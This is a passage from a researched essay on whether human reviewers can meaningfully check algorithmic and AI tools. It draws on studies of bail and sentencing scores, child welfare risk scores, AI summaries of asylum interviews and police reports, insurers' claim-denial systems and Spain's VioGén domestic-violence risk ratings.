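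The effect on racial disparities was harder to interpret. They did not measurably change across the state, but they grew in the courts where the scores had most influence. In those courts, black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The tool also predicted reoffending poorly. Even the researchers' improved version explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending, so judges may have had little to gain by following its scores.

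Stevenson and Doleac think that reluctance to jail young people probably affects bail decisions too, whatever the law says, and that earlier researchers therefore mistook some mercy for bad prediction. This is a good objection, but it does not explain the poor predictions of most judges in the bail study. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they analysed age groups separately, and mercy towards the young does not explain why a judge detains low-risk people after hearing about another person's crime.

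### A trial in which little changed

The studies in Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city used ordinary court records to approximate an experiment, but Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a real one. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated a Public Safety Assessment for everyone who came to a first hearing after arrest. This tool rates the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, and a formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. Staff gave the judge a printout only when the case number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job, family and time in the area.

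Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first part of the trial, in which judges mostly chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. Judges made the same choice as the tool in about 75 percent of cases when they had seen its recommendation and in about 70 percent when they had not, so most of the agreement would have happened without the advice.

Seeing the tool's recommendation did not significantly change how often the judges were right, and they did not clearly get better at choosing when to override it. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it would have required cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it.

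This need not contradict the finding that an algorithm beat 90 percent of judges elsewhere, because the two studies made different comparisons. The bail study held the number of releases fixed. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in 36 percent of the cases where judges worked without it, while the judges imposed it in only 25 percent. A tool that recommends bail more often will recommend more needless bail, even if it ranks defendants well. This hurts the tool's results most when the outcome measured is violent crime. Only about 5 percent of defendants went on to commit a violent crime, so nearly every decision in favour of cash bail counts as a mistake, and the more lenient of the two will almost certainly make fewer mistakes. The Dane County result is good evidence against letting that tool decide at its existing cut-off, but weaker evidence that judges predicted better than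 it did.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to decide the cases. Its decisions, based on only a dozen recorded characteristics and no hearing, were also harsher than the judges'. Because no judge saw these decisions, the study cannot show what happens when a judge takes a language model's advice. Newer models might also perform differently.

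Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). They found that the tool shifted decisions modestly. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent were released on a promise when the recommendation was available and 58 percent when it was not. But they found no significant change in missed court dates, crime, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness. New crimes occurred in 28 percent of cases with the tool and 27 percent without it.

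Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they call a best guess. The tool may have been poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court did so only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have done little to deter people. They estimate that the bail decision changed the behaviour of about 5 percent of arrested people, while the rest would have appeared or absconded regardless. If that is right, even a judge who corrected every mistake in the advice could barely have affected the results. It would also be slightly odd to call a decision to require cash bail "correct" when the person then commits the crime anyway.

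### When the score itself was wrong

In the court studies, the tools worked as designed, and their errors were wrong predictions about particular people. In Allegheny County, the child welfare hotline's risk score was sometimes miscalculated. After the county introduced the score in August 2016, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros, so the calculation could omit a family's earlier dealings with child welfare. Workers saw scores that differed from the ones the model should have produced, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot.

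The fault created an accidental experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores that workers saw with the correct ones, which the researchers calculated later. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, both before and after the county began using the tool. They left out calls about bodily injury and sexual abuse, which the law required the county to investigate.

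Workers took the tool's scores into account but also used their own judgement. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after the tool arrived, but afterwards more of the investigations concerned families with high scores. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. Even when the fault had lowered a very high foster care score by more than 12 points, workers investigated as often as when such a score was displayed correctly.

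Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. In the middle of the range, they investigated families with an inflated score about as often as families correctly given the same score. They did correct inflated scores at the top of the range, where the tool flagged families and closing a case required a supervisor's approval. There they investigated 66 percent of all flagged families, but 57 percent of those flagged by mistake.

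These results are the best evidence that ordinary staff can protect people from a faulty system, but it is less clear that anyone noticed a fault. A worker who saw a low score and then read about three earlier investigations in the county's database may have decided from those records alone to send someone, without asking why the score was low. The researchers partly credit the workers' continued access to the records and the fact that they had learned the job before the score existed. They wonder whether staff hired later would do as well.

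The benchmark is also imperfect because the corrected score is only a prediction, so the researchers checked what happened after the visits. Among investigated families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, social workers opened a case for more than half, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range. That supports the workers' judgement, though the social worker who made the visit may have been responding to the same history in the file. The check also leaves out families whose calls the workers closed, because nobody visited them.

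*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research on a similar accident in Maryland, where human mistakes produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The hotline workers had more trouble with errors that were too harsh. Whether people are better at resisting harsh or lenient errors seems to depend on the job.

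### Whether the children were safer

Workers who agree with a corrected score may still fail to protect a child. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested protection more directly in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. They gave some child protection workers access to an algorithm while they decided which reports to investigate. They then counted hospital admissions, which the agency does not control. Admissions for child injuries were 29 percent lower when workers had the algorithm than when they decided without it. The benefits were greatest for disadvantaged groups, and the agency investigated Black children less.

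Workers with the tool got better at finding the children in danger at every level of predicted risk, apparently because it led them to study other information in the file more closely. The improvement did not come from sending investigators to the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and algorithm together also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, which would make this a rare case in which the person and the tool each contributed something.

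Some injured children never reach a hospital, so hospital records miss them, and parents who fear an investigation may be slower to seek care. Injury admissions are also uncommon, so a 29 percent change can involve fairly few children. The trial cannot show that any one override was correct, because the workers' use of the tool and their departures from it both contributed to the result.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports another randomised trial, of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer attention, and some supervisors received a risk score with the usual records. Those who did placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities had grown.

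Part of that fall may be almost automatic, because a child who has left home is less likely to be the subject of another report about that home. Even so, the score helped supervisors concentrate on a small group of cases instead of treating more families as dangerous. Both trials suggest that advice is more useful when it helps someone decide which cases to examine closely. The Dane County judge received it when she was making her decision, and may have had no effective remedy available even if she understood the risk perfectly.

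### Hiring against the test

Hiring managers have more freedom than judges to follow a hunch, and doing so has led to poor results. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers and introduced a job test for applicants. According to the conference version by Li, Hoffman and Kahn, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare locations that already had it with those that did not.

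Hoffman and colleagues measured the quality of a hire by how long the person stayed. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer than those hired without it. Managers could still choose an applicant with a worse result over one with a better result, and some did so much more often than others. In comparisons of managers with similar pools of applicants, workers left sooner if they were hired by managers who appeared to overrule the test more often.

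Length of stay is only one thing an employer might want, and a manager could reasonably prefer a brilliant salesman who will leave in six months to a mediocre one who will stay for three years. The comparison is between managers, so it does not prove that each decision to overrule the test was a mistake, and applicants who were never hired have no tenure to measure. But if managers had generally seen something valuable that the test missed, the people they hired against its recommendation should have stayed at least as long as those it favoured. A manager may trust her judgement of interviews for years without learning that the applicants she turned down would have stayed.

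### When overrides help

None of these researchers varied all the conditions that might separate good overrides from bad ones, so comparisons between settings are partly guesswork. The clearest difference is in what the decision-maker knew that the tool did not.

The hotline workers could hear the caller and see the correct records, which contradicted the score. This is close to Meehl's broken leg, since the missing fact was definite and plainly relevant. The successful bail judges seem to have found facts of the same sort, such as an untreated addiction or an inability to pay. Most judges also had private information from seeing the defendant and hearing the lawyers, but they could not tell which parts of it mattered. Access to the person is therefore not enough to make an override wise. An agency that wants useful overrides could start by asking staff which fact the tool lacked.

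Feedback might teach people the difference, but most decision-makers get lopsided feedback, and more of it could make their decisions worse. A bail judge hears about the released defendant who commits a violent crime, but never about the jailed one who would have stayed out of trouble. The less skilled judges' reaction to another defendant's arrest shows how one vivid case can sway later decisions. In Allegheny County, visits to families gave the agency some evidence about its decisions to investigate, but much less about the calls it closed without investigating.

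The effect of having more time is harder to assess. The Allegheny researchers think it helped that workers had time to inspect the records behind the score, and the workers in *Better Together?* appear to have used the tool as a prompt to read more. Someone with only a minute to decide could do neither. But the trials randomised access to a score and did not test whether more time improved overrides. A hiring manager with a mistaken theory about applicants might just make more exceptions if given more time.

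A decision-maker's personal stakes can change a decision without improving it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and there was little change in missed court dates or new crimes. Albright found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because they gave judges less to lose from a mistake.

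Virginia designed the sex-offender part of its tool to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, yet sex offenders' sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score reduced the political risk of being lenient, though they could not test this. In Allegheny County, a worker who wanted to override a score at the top of the scale only had to talk to her supervisor, and workers still closed a third of those cases. A judge who expects an override to appear in an opponent's campaign advertisement has much more to fear, even when she has good reason to think the score is wrong.

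## What changes when AI writes the summary that the decision-maker reads?

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could make up for a faulty score because the family's records were still on their screens, and they might notice that the score didn't fit. A summary usually replaces the records, since its purpose is to save someone from reading them. If it leaves something out, the reader has nothing to compare it with unless she opens the source.

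Suppose an official must decide whether to grant a woman asylum. The file runs to 60 pages, mostly a transcript of her interview, and software cuts it to two. According to the summary, she fled after police arrested her brother, and she went home for two weeks in 2023. Both statements are true. She mentions the visit on page 14, but on page 41, while answering a different question, she explains that her mother was dying and she spent the whole visit hidden in her aunt's back room. The summary omits this explanation. The official concludes, reasonably enough, that someone who goes home for a visit cannot be very afraid, and refuses the claim.

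At two minutes a page, the official would need two hours to read the file and four minutes to read the summary. The summary is clear and every sentence in it is accurate, so nothing in it prompts the official to read the file.

Officials have always relied on colleagues' notes, which also leave things out. But an official can ask a colleague what she omitted, and learns over the years whose notes to distrust. A careless colleague also affects only her own cases, while software that tends to drop explanations given late in an interview may do so in every file it handles.

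### Does checking cost as much as reading?

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, that human oversight is incoherent for many tasks of this kind. They start with narrow tools built for one task, such as estimating the risk of reoffending. The tool does the calculation with a known error rate, and the person decides whether the output makes sense given what else she knows, without having to redo the calculation.

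A general-purpose model that summarises evidence does the analysis the decision-maker would otherwise have done herself. To find a mistake in it, she must either already know the correct analysis, in which case she did not need the summary, or work it out, which repeats the work the tool was meant to save. Relins and Birks conclude that an agency gets the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes the oversight.

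They also think that prose is harder to test than a score, because "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead." A model might habitually describe one ethnic group's behaviour as aggressive and another's as distressed. Someone reading one summary at a time would probably miss the pattern.

The argument holds for the asylum file if the official wants to be certain that nothing is missing. But agencies rarely check anything that thoroughly, and quicker checks can still catch some errors. The software could link each sentence of the summary to its source passage. The official could then click on the sentence about the visit home, go to page 14 and confirm it in seconds. With these links, she should catch most invented or garbled statements. But no link will take her to the aunt's back room on page 41, because the summary does not mention it.

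The agency could also list facts that often decide claims and have staff search the transcript for them. If the list included visits home, the official would probably find page 41. This method can catch omissions that somebody anticipated, but not a decisive fact that nobody thought to list, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

Checking a random sample of files shows managers roughly how often the tool fails. Suppose the agency handles 1,000 such files a month, 90 summaries have serious faults, and staff fully check 100 files chosen at random. They spend 200 hours instead of 2,000 and find about nine of the faulty summaries. That may be enough to make managers withdraw the tool, but it doesn't protect the other 81 people that month.

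Relins and Birks's dilemma also depends on the reviewer not knowing the source, but the woman knows what she said. If the agency sent her or her lawyer the two pages in a language she reads, she could point out the missing explanation within minutes. She would have little reason to mention omissions that help her, so the official could not rely on her to find every omission, but it is hard to think of an easier check against wrongful refusal.

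### Asylum interviews

The British government has introduced a tool much like the one in the example. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing by Alsherif and Deen (2026), it uses the language model GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that in pilots in 2024, decision-makers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 percent. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one, so users apparently still read a good deal of the transcript. The staff logged their own cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without.

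Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it, and removed 9 percent for being inaccurate or missing information. The 23 minutes count only the decision-makers' time. If a specialist needed longer than that to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript, which seems likely, the pilot lost time overall.

The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. This is reassuring about summaries that have passed an expert check, but it doesn't show what happens when a flawed one reaches the decision-maker. None of the 11 users interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but an official who never learned that a summary had left something out would probably have said the same.

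Six of the 26 users who replied to the survey (23 percent) were not fully confident in the summaries. Some interviewees said they had saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple. This modestly supports the view that links to the transcript make checking quicker, although the Home Office did not test a version with links.

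The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. Asked in Parliament how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, the minister Alex Norris replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). He did not mention specialists checking each summary first, and the arrangements for feedback and continuing evaluation were still being worked out.

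Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers do not have to check the tool's output against the original. Their objection is compatible with the minister's answer, since an official can read a whole transcript with the summary's version of events already in mind and pass over a sentence that complicates it. If officials do read everything closely, the summary mainly serves as a refresher when they return to a case after several weeks, and larger savings would have to come from reading less.

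Alsherif and Deen also say that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tool or let them see and correct their summaries, so applicants cannot catch errors. No one outside the department knows which applicants had the faulty summaries. The Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the 9 percent could be unevenly spread across nationalities, languages or complex cases. The pilots were too small for the Home Office to test for all such differences in outcomes.

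### When the reader was in the room

A social worker who uses AI to write up a visit can check the summary more easily than the asylum official can, because she heard the conversation. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes a study of 17 British local authorities by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body where Parker is an associate director. Social workers had caught serious errors in AI-written records, including false reports that someone was having suicidal thoughts. A worker who was at the meeting can spot such an error without replaying the recording.

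Researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 2025, according to a digest of the study by the social care organisation CASCAIDr (2026). The AI tools misheard accents and dialects, and put jokes and remarks about pets into children's files. Some workers spent an hour checking the output, while others skimmed it for a few minutes and pasted it into the case system. Because people could report only the errors they caught, the interviews don't measure how many remained in the files of those who skimmed.

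A worker's memory of a visit is a limited check on the summary. It is most reliable on the day of the visit and less so later in the week, after the worker has seen several other families. Workers are also more likely to notice something the summary made up than something it left out. Parker thinks a slight but persistent gender bias would be harder for a worker to notice than a plain falsehood, and she wants councils to set aside some of the time saved for review. If managers use that time to raise caseloads instead, workers will have less time to check summaries just when they rely on the tool more.

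Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, an official record of the tool of that name, requires staff to review the transcript and correct omissions before copying anything into the case system. The rule is sensible, but the transcript is itself the software's version of what people said. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute had earlier evaluated Magic Notes, drawing on 91 staff in three councils. Staff reported benefits but sometimes had to make time-consuming corrections, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*.

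AI-written notes should be compared with the notes the worker would have written herself. Parker accepts that these tools, used responsibly, may produce records at least as good as those of an overstretched social worker. In a South Korean trial described in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave four social workers an AI note-taker for two weeks, and the workers reported that it brought up information they had missed during interviews. Someone who is listening, writing and watching a toddler will miss things that a recorder captures. Little is known about whether better notes lead to better decisions, because councils have mostly measured hours saved and assessments completed.

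Police officers have a similar advantage when they write about an incident they attended. Axon's Draft One turns body-camera audio into a draft report. One police department claimed in a testimonial that the tool had cut writing time by 82 percent, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*. But *No man’s hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in which the tool did not make report writing faster. According to Techdirt, officers spent much of their time removing irrelevant material, correcting errors and adding important facts that the draft had missed.

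This is close to what Relins and Birks's argument predicts. In Hertfordshire, England, a different tool drafted witness statements from interviews with victims of domestic abuse. It added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to Adams's summary of the research, which is quoted by the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the drafts were less readable than officers' own statements and contained some invented material. Less readable statements are presumably also harder for victims to correct.

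Draft One can also leave out something an officer saw but did not say aloud, because the recording will not contain it. A deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, made this point in remarks quoted by EFF, a digital rights group. Even a reader who compared the draft with the full transcript would find nothing missing. The officer has to remember what she saw, which is easier before she has read a fluent account that leaves it out.

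### The next reader

*Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) explains that a police report is often the only official account of an incident and can affect detention and plea bargains. Supervisors, prosecutors and judges were not at the scene, so when AI drafts the report, they depend on whatever checking the officer did.

In a later experiment, Adams and other researchers asked 92 senior officers to review reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. The officers had an average of about 22 years' experience of approving reports. Of the 80 reports, 20 were drafted with the AI tool Draft One, and the officers did no better than chance at identifying them. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but approved both kinds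 at the same rate, about 22 percent.

Adams and his co-authors regard this as a failure of oversight, because supervisors also rated the AI reports as less complete but approved them no less often. However, supervisors rejected nearly four in five reports overall, so they were not approving them automatically. The experiment included 354 evaluations, perhaps 90 of them of AI reports, so it could have missed a difference of several percentage points in approval rates. The accuracy ratings are also the judgements of experienced readers, who may be wrong. Still, the result suggests that a second reader who has vague doubts about a draft will not reliably reject it.

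In Axon's own study, 24 experts judged Draft One's reports equal to or better than officers' reports on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. Police Magazine's account does not list accuracy among the qualities judged. Axon also offers departments the option of inserting absurd sentences into drafts, such as one about a flying squirrel, to test whether officers read the drafts. ACLU (2024) reports that Axon's chief executive conceded that agencies' feedback on this was "not-great." An officer who deletes such a sentence has at least read the draft, but she may still have forgotten to add a detail it left out, such as a knife on the kitchen table.

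### Job interviews and Colorado's exclusion

Some hiring software interviews candidates with no other person present. Amazon Connect Talent can conduct an interview, transcribe it, analyse the answers and show the recruiter a dashboard, according to TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail*. There is much less evidence on interview summaries than on police reports, and there seem to be no good figures on how often they mislead recruiters. The recruiter is in a similar position to the asylum official, but has less time for each case. A candidate may explain that she left work for two years to nurse her father, while the recruiter reads only that she has a two-year gap. TechTarget recommends that employers keep enough records to reconstruct what the candidate said, what the AI highlighted and what the recruiter reviewed. These records would help after a complaint, but a rejected candidate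 who never sees the summary may not know she has grounds for one.

Colorado's new law on automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers employment but excludes tools that an organisation uses solely for administrative functions such as summarising, organising, translating or drafting material for human review (Mondaq, 2026). Under interim draft rules of October 2026, such tools may assist the person who reviews a contested decision, but that person must also consider the relevant primary evidence.

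There are good reasons for the exclusion. Without it, an employer might have to send legal notices because a recruiter used software to translate a letter or tidy her notes. Unlike a score or ranking, a plain summary doesn't indicate which applicants to prefer. Broad duties could also discourage small employers from using tools that help their staff get through applications they would otherwise barely read.

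The argument against the exclusion is that a summary can settle a decision without recommending anything, as in the asylum example. Relins and Birks describe an incident summary that looks like an administrative convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The exclusion may also encourage vendors to replace a low score with a paragraph about a candidate's "limited experience." The word "solely" might prevent this, because such a paragraph arguably contains a judgement about the person. The draft rules also presume that a score, classification or other inference influenced a decision if it screened the information available to the decision-maker and the decision was consistent with it. It is unclear whether either provision would cover a neutral summary that leaves out the nursing.

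For scores, the draft rules let an employer rebut that presumption partly by showing that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial primary evidence. Colorado could apply the same test to summaries. If a recruiter reads the transcript and uses the summary to navigate it, there is little need for the law's extra protections. The exclusion is hard to defend if she reads only the summary, because the software has then selected all the evidence she sees about the candidate's interview.

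## How does review become a formality inside an organisation?

A recruiter may leave interview transcripts unopened because she is careless, or because her employer gave her forty candidates to review in one afternoon. Most experiments on automated advice leave out such workplace pressures, testing one person at a screen with no queue, no manager and no colleagues who close cases faster. In a workplace, these pressures can make it so difficult to disagree with a system that conscientious people stop doing it, even though nobody has told them to stop.

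### How agreeing becomes the easy option

A hypothetical benefits office shows how review can become a formality. Each caseworker decides 12 claims a day and spends 35 minutes on each. The agency then buys a tool that recommends whether to grant a claim. It justified the purchase by the staff time it expected to save, so managers raise the quota to 20 claims a day, which leaves 21 minutes for each. Managers also want to know why staff depart from the tool's advice, so they require a form that takes about 20 minutes to fill in whenever staff disagree, while agreeing takes only a click.

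A caseworker now closes roughly one fewer claim for each override she makes. At the end of the month, her manager looks at a chart of how many claims each caseworker closed and how often their decisions matched the tool's advice. On that chart, someone who overrides the tool three times a day looks slow and unusual.

The reviewer will probably still object when the tool has plainly confused two claimants with the same name. She is more likely to drop a vague doubt that would take an hour of phone calls to settle. Yet when the records are missing a decisive fact, the first sign is often a vague doubt, and someone has to make the calls to find out whether the fact exists.

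A form that asks staff to explain their overrides has some merit. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse when they overrode the algorithm, so the extra work might usefully discourage hunches, especially since a definite fact is quicker to write down than an impression. But an agency that asks for reasons only when staff disagree never learns why they agreed, and in a busy office the only reason may be that the score was low.

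Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe nominal review as "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer may be short of time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. Their perspective article does not estimate how common this is. An organisation can take away any of these five things while leaving the reviewer's formal powers intact, as managers did in the Polish employment offices where they discouraged advisers from changing a job seeker's category. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, thinks staff must be able to object without penalty, because otherwise nobody will object.

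### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Citing internal documents and former executives, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in 2023 for ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, that doctors at the health insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to identify claims that did not meet certain requirements. According to later lawsuits, Cigna sent these claims in large numbers to doctors, who signed the denials.

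The documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, with doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) highlights one medical director who is said to have rejected 60,000 claims in one month, which would have taken her about 20 hours at the average speed. ProPublica and the plaintiffs' law firm concluded that doctors could work this fast only by confirming decisions in bulk.

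Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple process that sped up payments to clinicians for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. It said that PxDx was not powered by AI or an algorithm, and that the federal agency that runs Medicare had used similar processes for many years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. In court, Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory".

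Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to the patient. A doctor cannot find out in 1.2 seconds that her case is unusual, and the doctor's click adds nothing if the rules are already right for her claim. Cigna could have defended a fully automatic process that offered a quick appeal, and some patients might have been better off with one. However, the plaintiffs allege that Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*), so the dispute is partly about whether Cigna advertised a review that did not take place.

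According to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), a federal court in California allowed the class action to proceed on 31 March 2025. The ruling did not establish that the allegations were true. In January 2026, Law360's case page, *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corp., et al*, linked the case to an article on the health AI lawsuits to watch that year.

### A target tied to the forecast

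A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another American insurer, concerns pressure on staff more directly. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, through which private companies provide public health insurance. Some members go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation. A subsidiary, naviHealth, manages this care, and its tool nH Predict estimates, among other things, how long each patient will stay.

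InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT. According to STAT, internal documents showed that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the number of days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that allows a difference of less than five hours. A nurse who wanted three more days for someone recovering slowly would miss the goal, however good her reasons. UnitedHealth has said it uses the algorithm only as "a guide".

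UnitedHealth Group gave a fuller answer in February 2026 in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether a patient still qualifies refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. UnitedHealth maintains that only the medical directors deny coverage, and that they examine each patient's clinical information and do not rely on nH Predict.

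The forecast can affect who loses coverage even if the physician who decides never sees it. According to the filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review a patient's stay, although the final choice of date is theirs. If two patients in the same condition have forecasts of 14 and 21 days, a coordinator who follows the forecasts may refer the first to a physician a week before anyone questions the second patient's stay. However carefully the physician decides that case, she would be reviewing it because of the forecast.

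UnitedHealth objected to handing over many of the documents that would show how staff worked in practice. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required the company to produce records of how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. The order also covers documents about the tool's intended benefits and the work of the company's internal AI Review Board, but not the source code.

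The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company started using the contractor and the tool together, so the increase does not isolate the tool's effect. The judge left open whether nH Predict is used to decide coverage at all. Most of the original claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining dispute is mainly about contract, since UnitedHealth promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say they did not. At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the court extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October, according to its *Minute Entry*. The evidence for the 1 percent goal therefore remains a press report about internal documents, and the evaluation records may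 confirm or undermine it.

### Spain's risk levels

The companies in the two insurance cases had a financial interest in denials. Spain's interior ministry has no such interest in leaving women unprotected, but similar pressures may affect its police. Since 2007, most Spanish forces have used a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers 35 questions about the abuse, the man and the woman's circumstances, and the software assigns a risk level, which largely determines what the police do next. The figures below come from El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026).

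| Risk level | Women, April 2026 | Police contact |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 86,663 | Every 60 days |
| Medium | 14,404 | Every 30 days |
| High | 1,023 | Every 7 days |
| Extreme | 22 | Every 72 hours, with permanent protection |

Critics often point out that officers accept the software's risk level 95 percent of the time. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* both trace this figure to a 2014 study, which is too old to describe what officers do now. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, an outside audit by a group that studies the social effects of technology, treats the figure as evidence that an algorithm is making the decision. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers about how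 police use the tool because nobody has done the studies.

Officers are likely to be reluctant to depart from the score. Laura Madrugador, a delegate of the police union JUPOL who works in a specialist unit, told El Español that officers can raise the level by only one step. If the software rates a woman's risk as "low" and Madrugador judges from experience that it is "high", she can raise it only to "medium". She also said that overstretched provinces have one officer for every 100 victims. That officer would have to make about 600 contacts a year if all 100 women were at low risk, and about 1,200 if all were at medium risk. Raising a woman's level therefore adds work for officers who already cannot keep up. Madrugador has an interest in arguing for more staff, but Madrid's regional government gave the same ratio when it asked for a review of the system in October 2026 (Infobae's *La mitad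 de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026)).

Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, calls the level a "pre-decision" because it comes with a set of police measures. An officer who accepts the level has a plan ready, while one who rejects it must defend a different plan. This is a legal analysis that did not involve observing officers at work, but it fits what Madrugador describes.

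Accepting VioGén's risk level can have terrible consequences. In January 2025, in Benalmádena, a woman called Lina reported threats by her former partner, and VioGén rated her risk as medium. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner. The medium rating gave an officer 30 days to follow up. If an officer had raised the rating to high, someone would have contacted her within a week, although nobody can know whether that would have saved her. A court had also refused her a restraining order. Another judge of the Malaga court told the BBC that she treats VioGén as one element among several, and sometimes grants orders to women it rates at low risk.

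It is harder to tell how often such ratings are wrong. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, reported that at least 247 women had been killed by current or former partners after being assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of those deaths, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo reports this as 55 of 247, which greatly understates the share.

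Of the 98 women killed, 55 (56 percent) had been rated low risk. VioGén had classed about 85 percent of the women with active cases in late 2024 as facing little risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). If the proportion was similar in earlier years, women who were later killed were less likely than others to have had a low rating, so the ratings carry some information. Many deaths still occur in the low-rated group because it is so large. An officer needs time with each woman on this very long list to pick out the few in danger, since distrusting every low rating would not identify them.

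Sometimes an officer will know something that the software does not count. El Periódico's *Violencia digital o agresiones a embarazadas* (2026) reports that the ministry plans to add attempted strangulation as an indicator, along with assaults during pregnancy, digital violence and threats to kill the children. A ministry expert described strangulation as the main indicator of lethal violence where there has already been physical violence. Until the form changes, an officer who hears of an attempted strangulation has an excellent reason to rate the risk higher than the score does.

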